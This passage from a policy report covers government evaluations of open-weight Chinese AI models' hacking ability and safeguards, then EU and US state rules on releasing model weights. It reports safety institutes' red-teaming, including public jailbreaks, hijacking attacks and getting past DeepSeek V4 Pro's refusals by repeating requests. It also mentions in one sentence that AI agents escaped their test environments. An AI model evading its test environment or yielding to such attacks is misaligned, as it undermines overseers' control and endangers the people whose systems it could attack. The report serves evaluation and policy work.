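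Lutnick concluded from this that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". In its findings, CAISI warned of risks to app developers, consumers and national security, but did not address whether DeepSeek should have published the weights, which by then had been public for months.

Beijing-based Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. CAISI published its results on 12 December and called the model the most capable yet from a Chinese developer, though only a modest improvement on V3.1. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws, Kimi scored 50.5%, compared with 36.7% for V3.1 and 66.7% for Opus 4. On Cybench, another hacking test, Kimi and V3.1 tied at 40%, behind OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, at 49.5%.

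CAISI also measured censorship. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. This matters to a company choosing a model for its customers but has little to do with whether the weights are dangerous. CAISI did not recommend any action on the release. It noted that few people had adopted the model, which had a tenth as many downloads in its first month as R1 had in the same period.

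### DeepSeek V4 Pro and a score for general ability

By May 2026 CAISI was combining each model's results into one score and using the scores to estimate how far a model lagged behind others. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May, used nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

The method comes from research on school exams. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

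DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and GPT-5.5, a closed OpenAI model, scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times better odds of solving a given task, so it should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time. CAISI put the lag at about eight months because it judged that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out that much earlier.

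DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a lag of only about two months. The difference came largely from the choice of tests. V4 Pro did well on the public benchmarks that DeepSeek reported but worse on some that it did not report. One of these was PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so it could not have picked them to make DeepSeek look bad.

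V4 Pro was also cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven tests. DeepSeek had done worse in the September 2025 cost comparison. CAISI again made no recommendations to the developer or to people who might download the model.

### GLM-5.2

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), completed on 8 July and published on 17 July, described it as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6 from February 2026. The strongest closed models were by then well ahead of both of those models.

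| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (turning known flaws in Chrome's code into attacks) | 21% | 38% | 41% | 57% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (difficult hacking puzzles) | 39% | 48% | 71% | 66% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 42% | 61% | 78% | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91% | 91% | 96% | 93% |

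GLM-5.2 nearly matched the closed models on science questions but fell far behind on long practical tasks, which matter more for judging how much damage an attacker could do with it.

CAISI tested the safeguards separately. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with an obviously malicious purpose, even when testers used public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which involve the same kind of work without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI scored those answers for detail, not accuracy, so the results do not establish that GLM-5.2 could help someone make a weapon.

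CAISI's safeguard tests were much weaker than OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss. CAISI did not fine-tune GLM-5.2 or remove its refusals. It acknowledged that its results are therefore only a lower bound on misuse. Fine-tuning would probably change the biology results more than the hacking results, since the model already attempted every hacking task.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was also harder to hijack than other open models. None of 31 publicly known attacks turned it against its user. Z.ai had published no results of its own on hacking, hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI's report gave users information that the developer had not. The report contained no recommendation on whether to use or restrict the model.

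### Kimi K3, tested before its weights were out

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. In the meantime, the American and British institutes, CAISI and UK AISI, tested it together and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They updated the assessment in August.

One test used a practice company network called "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to one part of the network and must complete a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5.

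An attacker can repeat an attack that succeeds only one time in ten. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one success about 65% of the time. On a real network, though, failed attempts might alert the defenders. The practice network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route to the end. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended business networks if someone gave it a way in.

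On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, slightly more than CAISI had reported for it six days earlier. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code on the target, which the best American models achieved in 20 of 41 cases on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

The institutes ran only some of their hacking tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. They did not report any tests of biological risk or any tests of a version fine-tuned to be better at hacking. They made no recommendation about the weights.

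### UK AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates how long defenders have before an ability seen in closed models reaches open ones. The institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because each may have been the best open model at hacking when it was released.

The researchers calculate a lag by finding a leading closed model with a similar score and counting the months between the two release dates. On a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking weak encryption, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so the lag was a little over four months. The two models also scored similarly at each of the four levels of difficulty, from tasks for technically minded beginners to tasks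 for experts with ten years' experience. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which had been released five months earlier.

The researchers also used simulated networks, including "The Last Ones", to test whether the models could carry out a long attack without help. On these networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, so the lag was nearly seven months. The headline range of 4 to 7 months comes from these two comparisons for GLM-5.2. In unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the institute had found lags of 6 to 10 months.

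The range fits V4 Pro less well. On "The Last Ones", V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been the best model at hacking even when it was new. V4 Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on long attacks. An open model can catch up on individual skills and still be unable to combine them into a complete attack.

UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had only a few networks to test on. When a model gets stuck, the researchers also can't tell whether it lacks hacking skill or is bad at long tasks, a weakness a user could fix with better software around the model. The researchers did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so they probably underestimated them slightly. Refusals hardly affected the results, because repeating a request a few times was enough to get past V4 Pro's refusals.

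Price also affects how useful a model is to an attacker. A full-length attempt on a practice network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. This partly makes up for V4 Pro's lower ability on tasks where a failed attempt does no harm to the attacker, such as searching a downloaded program for flaws.

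### Why estimates of the lag differ

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had published a more general estimate on 29 May. Its *Open-weight models* puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, the bottom of the British range, but the two estimates measure different things.

| Estimate | Open models | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects, including private tests | About 8 months |
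| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best open model on each day from January to May | An index of many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability and hacking | About 6 months in general, about 4 in hacking |

The definition of "catching up" accounts for part of the difference. Epoch AI counts an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, and Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model from November 2025, scored 153.5. Because both scores are uncertain, a gap that small may count as a tie. If Epoch required the open model to score higher, the average lag would rise from four months to six.

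The estimates also differ in when they measure the lag. UK AISI measures it on the day a new open model comes out, when it is smallest. If no better open model had followed GLM-5.2, its four-month lag on short tasks would have grown to six months by mid-August, because it would still only have matched a model from February. Epoch averages the lag over every day, including the days between releases.

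The choice of tests probably explains much of the rest. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers work harder to improve their scores on public tests. Epoch warns that its estimate may be too low for this reason, and because leading companies do not always release their best closed models. CAISI, which uses some private tests, found a longer lag for V4 Pro.

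The trends also differ. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so by its measure the general lag had grown slightly, while UK AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk. Both could be right, since they cover different abilities and periods. UK AISI's figure is the better one for judging hacking risk, but neither is a safe guide to the risk from biological weapons.

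### Whether CAISI's comparisons favour American models

CAISI has an obvious reason to favour American models, because it belongs to a department that promotes American industry and its tasks under the Action Plan include looking for Chinese censorship and propaganda. Its published findings on DeepSeek and Kimi include no test of whether American models repeat US government talking points. Lutnick's remark that American AI "dominates" was a political statement, and the results were less one-sided than it suggested.

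Some of the comparisons also mix up the developer's nationality with the model's openness. CAISI compared GLM-5.2's safeguards with those of closed American products that had their external filters switched on. GLM-5.2 had no such filters because none come with the download. This is a fair comparison of what people use, but it does not show that Chinese developers train their models less carefully. Testing an American open-weight model in the same way would help separate the effect of nationality from that of openness.

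There is better evidence that CAISI measures ability fairly. It reproduced some of DeepSeek's and Z.ai's published scores to check that it was running the models properly. On mathematics tests it used the instructions Z.ai recommended, which raised GLM-5.2's scores by 5% to 10%. It also published results favorable to Chinese companies, such as V4 Pro's low cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking.

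UK AISI separately found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, the same comparison CAISI made. The two institutes work together, so they are not completely independent, but a British body has less reason to favor American companies. Outsiders still cannot check the private tests. On the published evidence, CAISI's measurements of ability deserve more trust than the political conclusions officials have drawn from them.

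### Using a lag to plan

In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had measured. If open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, an open model with similar ability would appear between August and November. That estimate could help hospitals and banks decide how quickly to replace old software, and help officials decide when a rule on open releases needs to be ready.

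This suggests that what NTIA called the "policymaking runway" in 2024 lasts roughly four months. That may be enough time to repair known flaws in important software, but it is rarely enough to pass a law. Defenders may have even less time in practice, because the four months start when a closed model is released, and many defenders get access to it later, if at all.

The August-to-November estimate is also uncertain. UK AISI warns that past lags do not predict whether open models will repeat April's jumps. They had not done so by the end of July, when Kimi K3 was still well behind the best closed models on both of the institutes' main tests. A developer could close the gap suddenly with a new training method, or reach the same ability and decide not to publish the weights.

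Even an accurately measured lag would be a poor limit on releases. Suppose a rule allowed developers to publish any model at least six months behind the best closed one. If a closed model could break into 45 of the 50 practice networks in April, the rule would let developers publish an open model that could do the same in October, however much damage it could cause. If closed models stopped improving, the rule would block even a harmless open model that had caught up with them. A lag can show when a decision will be needed, but someone still has to decide which abilities are too dangerous to publish.

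### Whether tests after release come too late

Most of this work cannot affect the release it examines, because published weights cannot be taken back, even if a report appears on the day of release. By the time CAISI reported on DeepSeek's models in September 2025, their downloads had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. The institutes have become faster since then, with CAISI taking about five weeks to publish results on Kimi K2 Thinking and a month for GLM-5.2.

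Results that arrive after a release can still help defenders, even though the developer can no longer act on them. If an institute finds that a free model can attack small, badly protected networks, their owners have a specific reason to improve their security. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had already urged organisations to strengthen their basic security and use AI in their defences. A warning helps much less when organisations lack the staff or money to respond, and it helps little against dangers such as a pandemic, where defences take years to build.

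Buyers can also use the results. A company that wants an AI assistant to read its email should know that R1-0528 was easy to hijack and that GLM-5.2 was much harder. This is probably the most direct benefit of CAISI's reports, because the company can choose another model. The reports do not restrain criminals, who may also find it useful to know which free model is best at hacking.

Test results for one released model provide a baseline for judging the next. Anyone judging the marginal risk of Kimi K3 could compare it with GLM-5.2, which the same institutes had measured on the same tests. This comparison is better evidence than a developer's claim that similar models already exist. It also showed how much the risk was growing between releases, as GLM-5.2 had reached step 11 of the practice attack and Kimi K3 reached step 17 about a month later.

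The Kimi K3 assessment also came closest to answering the objection about timing, because the institutes first published it four days before the promised release of the weights, when Moonshot could still have kept them private. A rule written in advance, such as a ban on publishing models that can complete "The Last Ones" on their own, would have given the result a clear consequence, but no such rule existed and neither institute could have enforced one. Moonshot then published the weights under a custom licence, as TechInformed reported.

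## 2024 to 2026: laws in Europe and the American states create enforcers

UK AISI and CAISI could report that Kimi K3 was able to attack a small company network, but they could not stop Moonshot from publishing it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand a developer's test records, examine a model itself and fine a developer that ignores a request to withdraw one. California and New York have also passed laws on the most advanced models, but these give officials much less say over a release than European law does. Illinois has taken up the subject in SB 315.

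### Which open models the EU AI Act covers

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and is phasing it in over several years. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes a hybrid system in which national authorities supervise most AI products and the European Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models. The Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 calculations and it can generate language, images or video. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, offering the weights for download counts as placing the model on the EU market, so the rules also apply to free releases.

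The law places the heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risks specific to the most advanced models that could significantly affect the EU. Article 51 presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*.

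A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six calculations per parameter per token of training text. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 calculations, nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek trained V3, which uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold. The presumption therefore covered Llama but not V3, even though DeepSeek reported better scores for V3 on most benchmarks.

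The Commission may designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It can also change the threshold as technology improves. A developer whose model is above the threshold must notify the Commission, but may argue that the model is exceptional and does not carry the risk. The Commission can then look at what the model does. Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek V3 both came out before the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, so their developers have until August 2027 to comply.

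Article 53 exempts developers of open models below the threshold from writing technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and usage information, and release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it.

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Other model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
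|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

Many open-weight models do not qualify. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines rule out developers that charge for the model, as CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains. They also rule out licences that restrict large users, such as Meta's Llama licence. The guidelines are not binding, but they indicate how the AI Office will read the law.

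Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists a further exemption in Article 54(6). Developers outside the EU normally have to appoint a representative there, but developers of open-source models without systemic risk do not. If the Commission later had concerns about such a model from a small Chinese laboratory, it might have no representative in Europe to contact.

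The open-source exemption does not apply above the threshold. The developer must do the same work as for a closed model and show that its safeguards are good enough for the kind of release it has chosen. The Act neither forbids publishing the weights nor sets a stricter limit for doing so.

### What a developer has to do before publishing

Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them, including by attacking them as a hostile user would, and to assess and reduce the risks they could pose across the EU. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the models and the computers that hold them from theft. Under Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, developers should test a model particularly before it first goes on the market.

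Some of these duties suit open models better than others. Testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, and reporting incidents is harder when people run their own copies. Protecting the weights from theft is pointless once anyone can download them, but it still matters in the months before publication, when a thief could release them without the developer's consent.

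The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and no Chinese developer was among the signatories that August, so the companies behind many of the best-known open-weight models had not signed.

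A signatory works through several steps before releasing a systemic-risk model:

- It writes a safety and security framework that explains how it will assess and limit risks, and gives the AI Office a copy.
- It examines at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, and harmful manipulation.
- It tests the model with methods that match what realistic misusers could do, which can include fine-tuning it.
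- It compares the results with levels of risk that it has defined in advance, leaves a safety margin, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.
- It writes a report for the AI Office that explains this decision and the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold.

The signatory has promised not to release a model with unacceptable risk until it has reduced that risk. Its safeguards must suit the way it plans to release the model. One option in the code is to keep the weights private at first and widen access in stages.

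The code also calls for outside evaluators. A signatory can do without them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the signatory searches and cannot find anyone qualified. The second exception could matter a good deal, because few organisations can securely fine-tune a large model to help with weapons.

The company still decides whether the risk is acceptable. Under the code, Heron's developer could set its limit at hacking five more practice networks than the best open model, find that Heron exceeded it by one, and keep the weights private. A bolder company could set the limit at ten and publish the weights of an equally capable model. The code requires a measurable limit, which Meta's 2025 framework lacked, but sets no common figure for how much extra hacking is too much.

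The code is more specific than earlier voluntary promises about who inside the company must answer for the decision. According to the Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a developer must assign four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who own it, and checking that the system works. At Heron's developer, the head of research might own the risk of hacking, a chief risk officer might monitor it, internal auditors might check both, and a committee of the board might oversee the whole arrangement.

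The executive who monitors risk should not also run research or product development. Meta's 2026 rules would fit badly with this, because the Chief AI Officer who approves releases also leads the division that builds the models. But separating the jobs helps only if the risk officer can hold up a release that the rest of the company wants.

The report's timing is a weakness when the model is open. A signatory normally gives the report to the AI Office by the day of release, but a signatory acting in good faith can send it up to 15 working days later if it provides an interim version. The AI Office might therefore not see the full reasoning until three weeks after people have begun copying the weights.

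### What the AI Office can order

The Commission has increasingly severe powers over general-purpose models, which the AI Office exercises on its behalf. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents a developer must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that is not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 93, it can then request that the developer make changes to comply, add safeguards against a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

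The Commission set out its right of access in July 2026, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It can ask for the weights, the source code and every kind of access the developer's own staff have. It can also require the developer to switch off logs that would reveal how officials are testing the model. When it chooses outside experts, it must consider any contracts they had with the developer or another developer over at least the previous 12 months.

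The right of access matters most before publication, because anyone can download the weights afterwards. It would let officials fine-tune an unreleased model themselves instead of relying on the developer's account of how it behaved. CAISI and UK AISI can do this only when a company agrees.

The same regulation gives the Commission the strongest power over an open release. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures before opening formal proceedings, including one that prevents a model "from being made available on the market". The Commission needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. If Heron's developer announced it would publish on Monday and had plainly skipped the required tests, the Commission could try to stop it the Friday before.

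A developer might challenge such an order in court. The Commission based the regulation on two articles that let it write detailed rules for evaluations and fines. Neither mentions emergency bans, and Article 93 of the Act only lets the Commission "request" that a developer restrict a model. The developer could argue that the Commission had used a procedural rule to give itself a new power. The Commission could reply that its power to protect the public would mean little if it had to wait for a full investigation, an argument that is especially strong when the model is open.

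The evidence requirement also limits the Commission. A developer that has run every test, explained its reasoning and concluded that a dangerous model is acceptable has not obviously broken a procedural rule. The Commission would have to argue that the conclusion was so poor that the developer had failed in its duty to reduce the risk.

Officials would also need to know about the problem in time. They will usually know that a large model exists, because the developer must notify them when it expects the model to pass the training threshold. They could ask for test results then, long before the release. If they wait for the developer's report, they may have no chance to act.

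Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules, gives misleading information, refuses access to a model or ignores a request to withdraw one. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is only €6 million, so the maximum would be €15 million. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

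These sums should worry a company that sells to Europeans, but would be much less of a worry to a laboratory with no European office, customers or bank account.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within a month, sending its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Andreas Mätzler, the lawyer who wrote *Takeaways* and whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative and takes the requests as a sign that it now expects developers to have their paperwork ready.

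One set of requests covered safety, security, outside testing and how developers monitor their models after release. The second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the Office. Mondaq adds that the Commission did not name the companies that received the safety questions, though Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

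The news site Arab 48 reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. It says the questions to those companies were about safety and security, whereas Mondaq says they were about training data and copyright. Mondaq's account, which separates the two groups, is probably more accurate. If so, most of the companies known to have received requests did not have to explain how dangerous their models were. A request does not mean that the Commission has found a breach.

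The safety questions followed a summer in which AI agents escaped from their test environments. In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time developers got their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report from the German technology site Heise. He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. The incidents he had in mind involved OpenAI's closed models, so they are a poor guide to how the Commission would treat a developer that wanted to publish weights.

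The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it can examine advanced models without relying on developers' reports. It has opened a complaints channel for downstream providers (2026), companies that build products on someone else's model. These companies may be the first to notice that an open model behaves differently from its documentation, but they also have a commercial reason to stay quiet, since a complaint could get the model their product needs withdrawn.

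On 27 November 2026 the AI Office announced a workshop for January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", in which outside evaluators get much the same access as employees to a developer's internal models, staff and documents over a long period. The Office's *Call for participants* asks who should count as qualified, how long the access should last, and when a developer may delay or black out part of a report. Embedded evaluators could see an open model months before its release, which would solve much of the timing problem. But the Office was still collecting proposals and had not required any developer to admit such evaluators.

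### What a withdrawal can achieve once people have copied the weights

Suppose Heron's developer publishes the weights on a Monday. By Friday, 40,000 people have downloaded them and 300 have uploaded altered versions. The Commission then finds that Heron can do serious damage and asks the developer to withdraw and recall it.

The developer can delete the files from its website and Hugging Face page, close its European API, stop publishing updates and ask customers to stop using the model. Law-abiding companies will hesitate to build on a model that the Commission considers unsafe, and someone who hears about Heron the following month will find it harder to get. The developer also faces a fine if it refuses, which gives other developers a reason to be careful.

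The 40,000 copies stay where they are because Heron's developer does not know who has them and cannot switch them off. It also does not control the 300 altered versions and has no right to delete them from other people's accounts. The Commission could ask the hosting site to help, but Article 93 concerns the developer. The Act's definition of recall covers returning an AI system or disabling its use, and the developer cannot make either happen for a copy on a stranger's computer.

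The request would also apply only to the EU market. The developer could leave the weights on an American or Chinese site and block European visitors, who could get around the block with ordinary software. Withdrawing an open model therefore mainly reduces further use by people who obey the law.

The rules on modified models leave another gap. Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The European Commission set the threshold this high so that ordinary fine-tuning would not bring legal duties. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that even above the threshold, a modifier is responsible only for the change, not the whole model.

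If Heron has 100 billion parameters and its training took 3 × 10^25 calculations, the threshold for becoming a provider under the Act by modifying it is 10^25 calculations. Training away its refusals with a million tokens of examples would take about 6 × 10^17, roughly 17 million times less than the threshold, so the person who does this and uploads the result is not a provider. If nobody knows how much computing went into the original, Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* gives a substitute threshold of one third of 10^25 for systemic-risk models, which is still far more than this kind of change would take.

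It makes sense to spare hobbyists and hospitals from a large developer's duties. But the amount of computing used to alter a model has little to do with how dangerous the change is, and some of the worst changes are among those that need the least. The person who made the altered version might still be prosecuted for helping with an attack, but the AI Act puts nearly all of the preventive work on the original developer, who has to foresee such changes before publishing the model.

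### European standards are still missing

The code is meant as a stopgap until Europe has a formal standard for general-purpose models. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write European standards with experts from industry and national standards bodies. If a developer followed a standard that the EU had formally recognised, the law would presume that the developer complied with the duties the standard covered. Signing the code helps a developer demonstrate compliance but does not give it that presumption.

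In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as tools for hiring or medical use. The standards were originally due in spring 2025, but the first draft, on how companies should manage quality, did not go out for public comment until that October. The draft does not cover when a developer may publish a model's weights.

A standard could specify how long to fine-tune a model during testing, which tools to give it and how to report the results. This would stop two developers from reaching opposite conclusions merely because one had tested less thoroughly. But industry experts play a large part in writing these standards, and they have no more right than a safety institute to decide how many additional break-ins Europeans should accept. Until a standard exists, the AI Office has to judge each developer's methods against the code and its own view of good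 practice.

### California's attempt to make developers liable before release

In 2024, California nearly gave a public official a way to stop a model's release. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations and cost more than $100 million. Before releasing one, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Such harms included mass deaths from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and costly cyberattacks on infrastructure. The bill would have forbidden a release if the risk of such a harm was unreasonable.

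The developer would still have made the first decision about whether to release a model, but the state attorney general could have challenged that decision in court, and a judge could have ordered the company not to release it. If a violation caused deaths or serious damage, or imminently threatened public safety, the company could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation.

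SB 1047 treated cheap changes to an open model much as the EU does. Someone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model would have legally become its developer. If they spent less, the original developer alone would have remained responsible for taking reasonable care to prevent harm. Before publishing a Llama model, Meta would therefore have had to consider what people might do to it with a few hundred dollars.

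That August, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in Fortune that the bill would hurt open-source development and university research. She objected to punishing developers for what others did with their models, and to requiring developers to be able to shut a model down. Wiener had already narrowed the shutdown rule to copies under the developer's control. This answered the objection that developers could not shut down copies held by others, but it also meant that the rule gave no protection once others had the weights.

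Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. DeepSeek V3, released three months later, supported his point about size because it used about a thirtieth of the computing needed to bring a model under the bill. But the veto also left California with no limit for large models.

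### The laws California and New York passed

Wiener returned with SB 53, a disclosure law that Newsom signed in September 2025. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards they apply, and how they review those decisions and safeguards before a release. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about serious incidents. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

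New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, which barred large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended version drops the ban and closely follows SB 53.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
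| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who it covers | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations and $100 million in training costs | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations, with the main duties on those with revenue above $500 million | As in California |
| Main duty | Do not release a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report incidents | As in California, with most incidents reported within 72 hours |
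| Open weights | Covered, but the shutdown rule applied only to copies the developer controlled | Covered, with no exemption | Covered, with no exemption |
| Enforcer | Attorney general, through the courts | Attorney general, through the courts | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

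Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act gives an official the power to approve or forbid a release, but under SB 53 California's attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework. Before SB 53, a company that broke such a promise risked little more than damage to its reputation. If Heron's developer were large enough and had published a rule against beating existing open models by more than five networks, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million for releasing Heron.

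This gives companies a reason to write vague promises, which are harder to enforce than numerical limits. A developer can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, a $1 million penalty might be much less than the cost of cancelling a major release.

The threshold of 10^26 operations further limits the two laws' effect on open models. The largest Llama 3.1 model, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, would have needed about 2.6 times as much computing to reach it. Many strong open-weight models come from developers that train efficiently or have modest revenue, so the two laws do not cover some releases that the AI Act covers or that the Commission could bring under it by designation.

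SB 53 contains an unusually careful rule about marginal risk. A developer need not count the danger of information that anyone can already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook or a website. It cannot excuse its model because a competitor's model gives the same answers. This partly prevents developers from using each release to justify the next. The rule deals with information, so it is less relevant to a model that carries out an attack itself.

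### Private certifiers and auditors

Two other Californian bills would bring in outside assessors. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, proposed that the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. A developer with a certified model could use the certificate as a defence if someone sued over an injury or damage to property. Certification would be voluntary, so a developer refused a certificate could still release its model, but it would lack that defence in court.

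That might influence a cautious company more than a $1 million penalty would, since the damages from a large cyberattack could be enormous. It would do less to compensate victims, because if a certifier wrongly approved Heron for open release, the people whose systems Heron damaged would find it harder to win a lawsuit. Certifiers would also depend on developers for business, and a developer would have reason to choose a lenient certifier, as Seger and colleagues had warned in 2023 about voluntary standards. The proposal relied on the attorney general to withdraw the licence of a certifier that did its job badly.

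Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1405 the same year. The bill would require people who carry out AI audits that state law requires to enrol with a state agency, and would let the public report misconduct by these auditors. It sets no limit on models and does not decide which ones need an audit, so it would matter for open releases only if another law required an audit before publication.

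### European supervision and American disclosure

The AI Act and SB 53 both let the developer make the first decision about release and set its own limit. If the EU's AI Office thinks the limit is too generous, it can demand the evidence, test the model, and ask the developer to add safeguards or withdraw the model, with a large fine for refusing. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can only check whether the company did what it said it would do.

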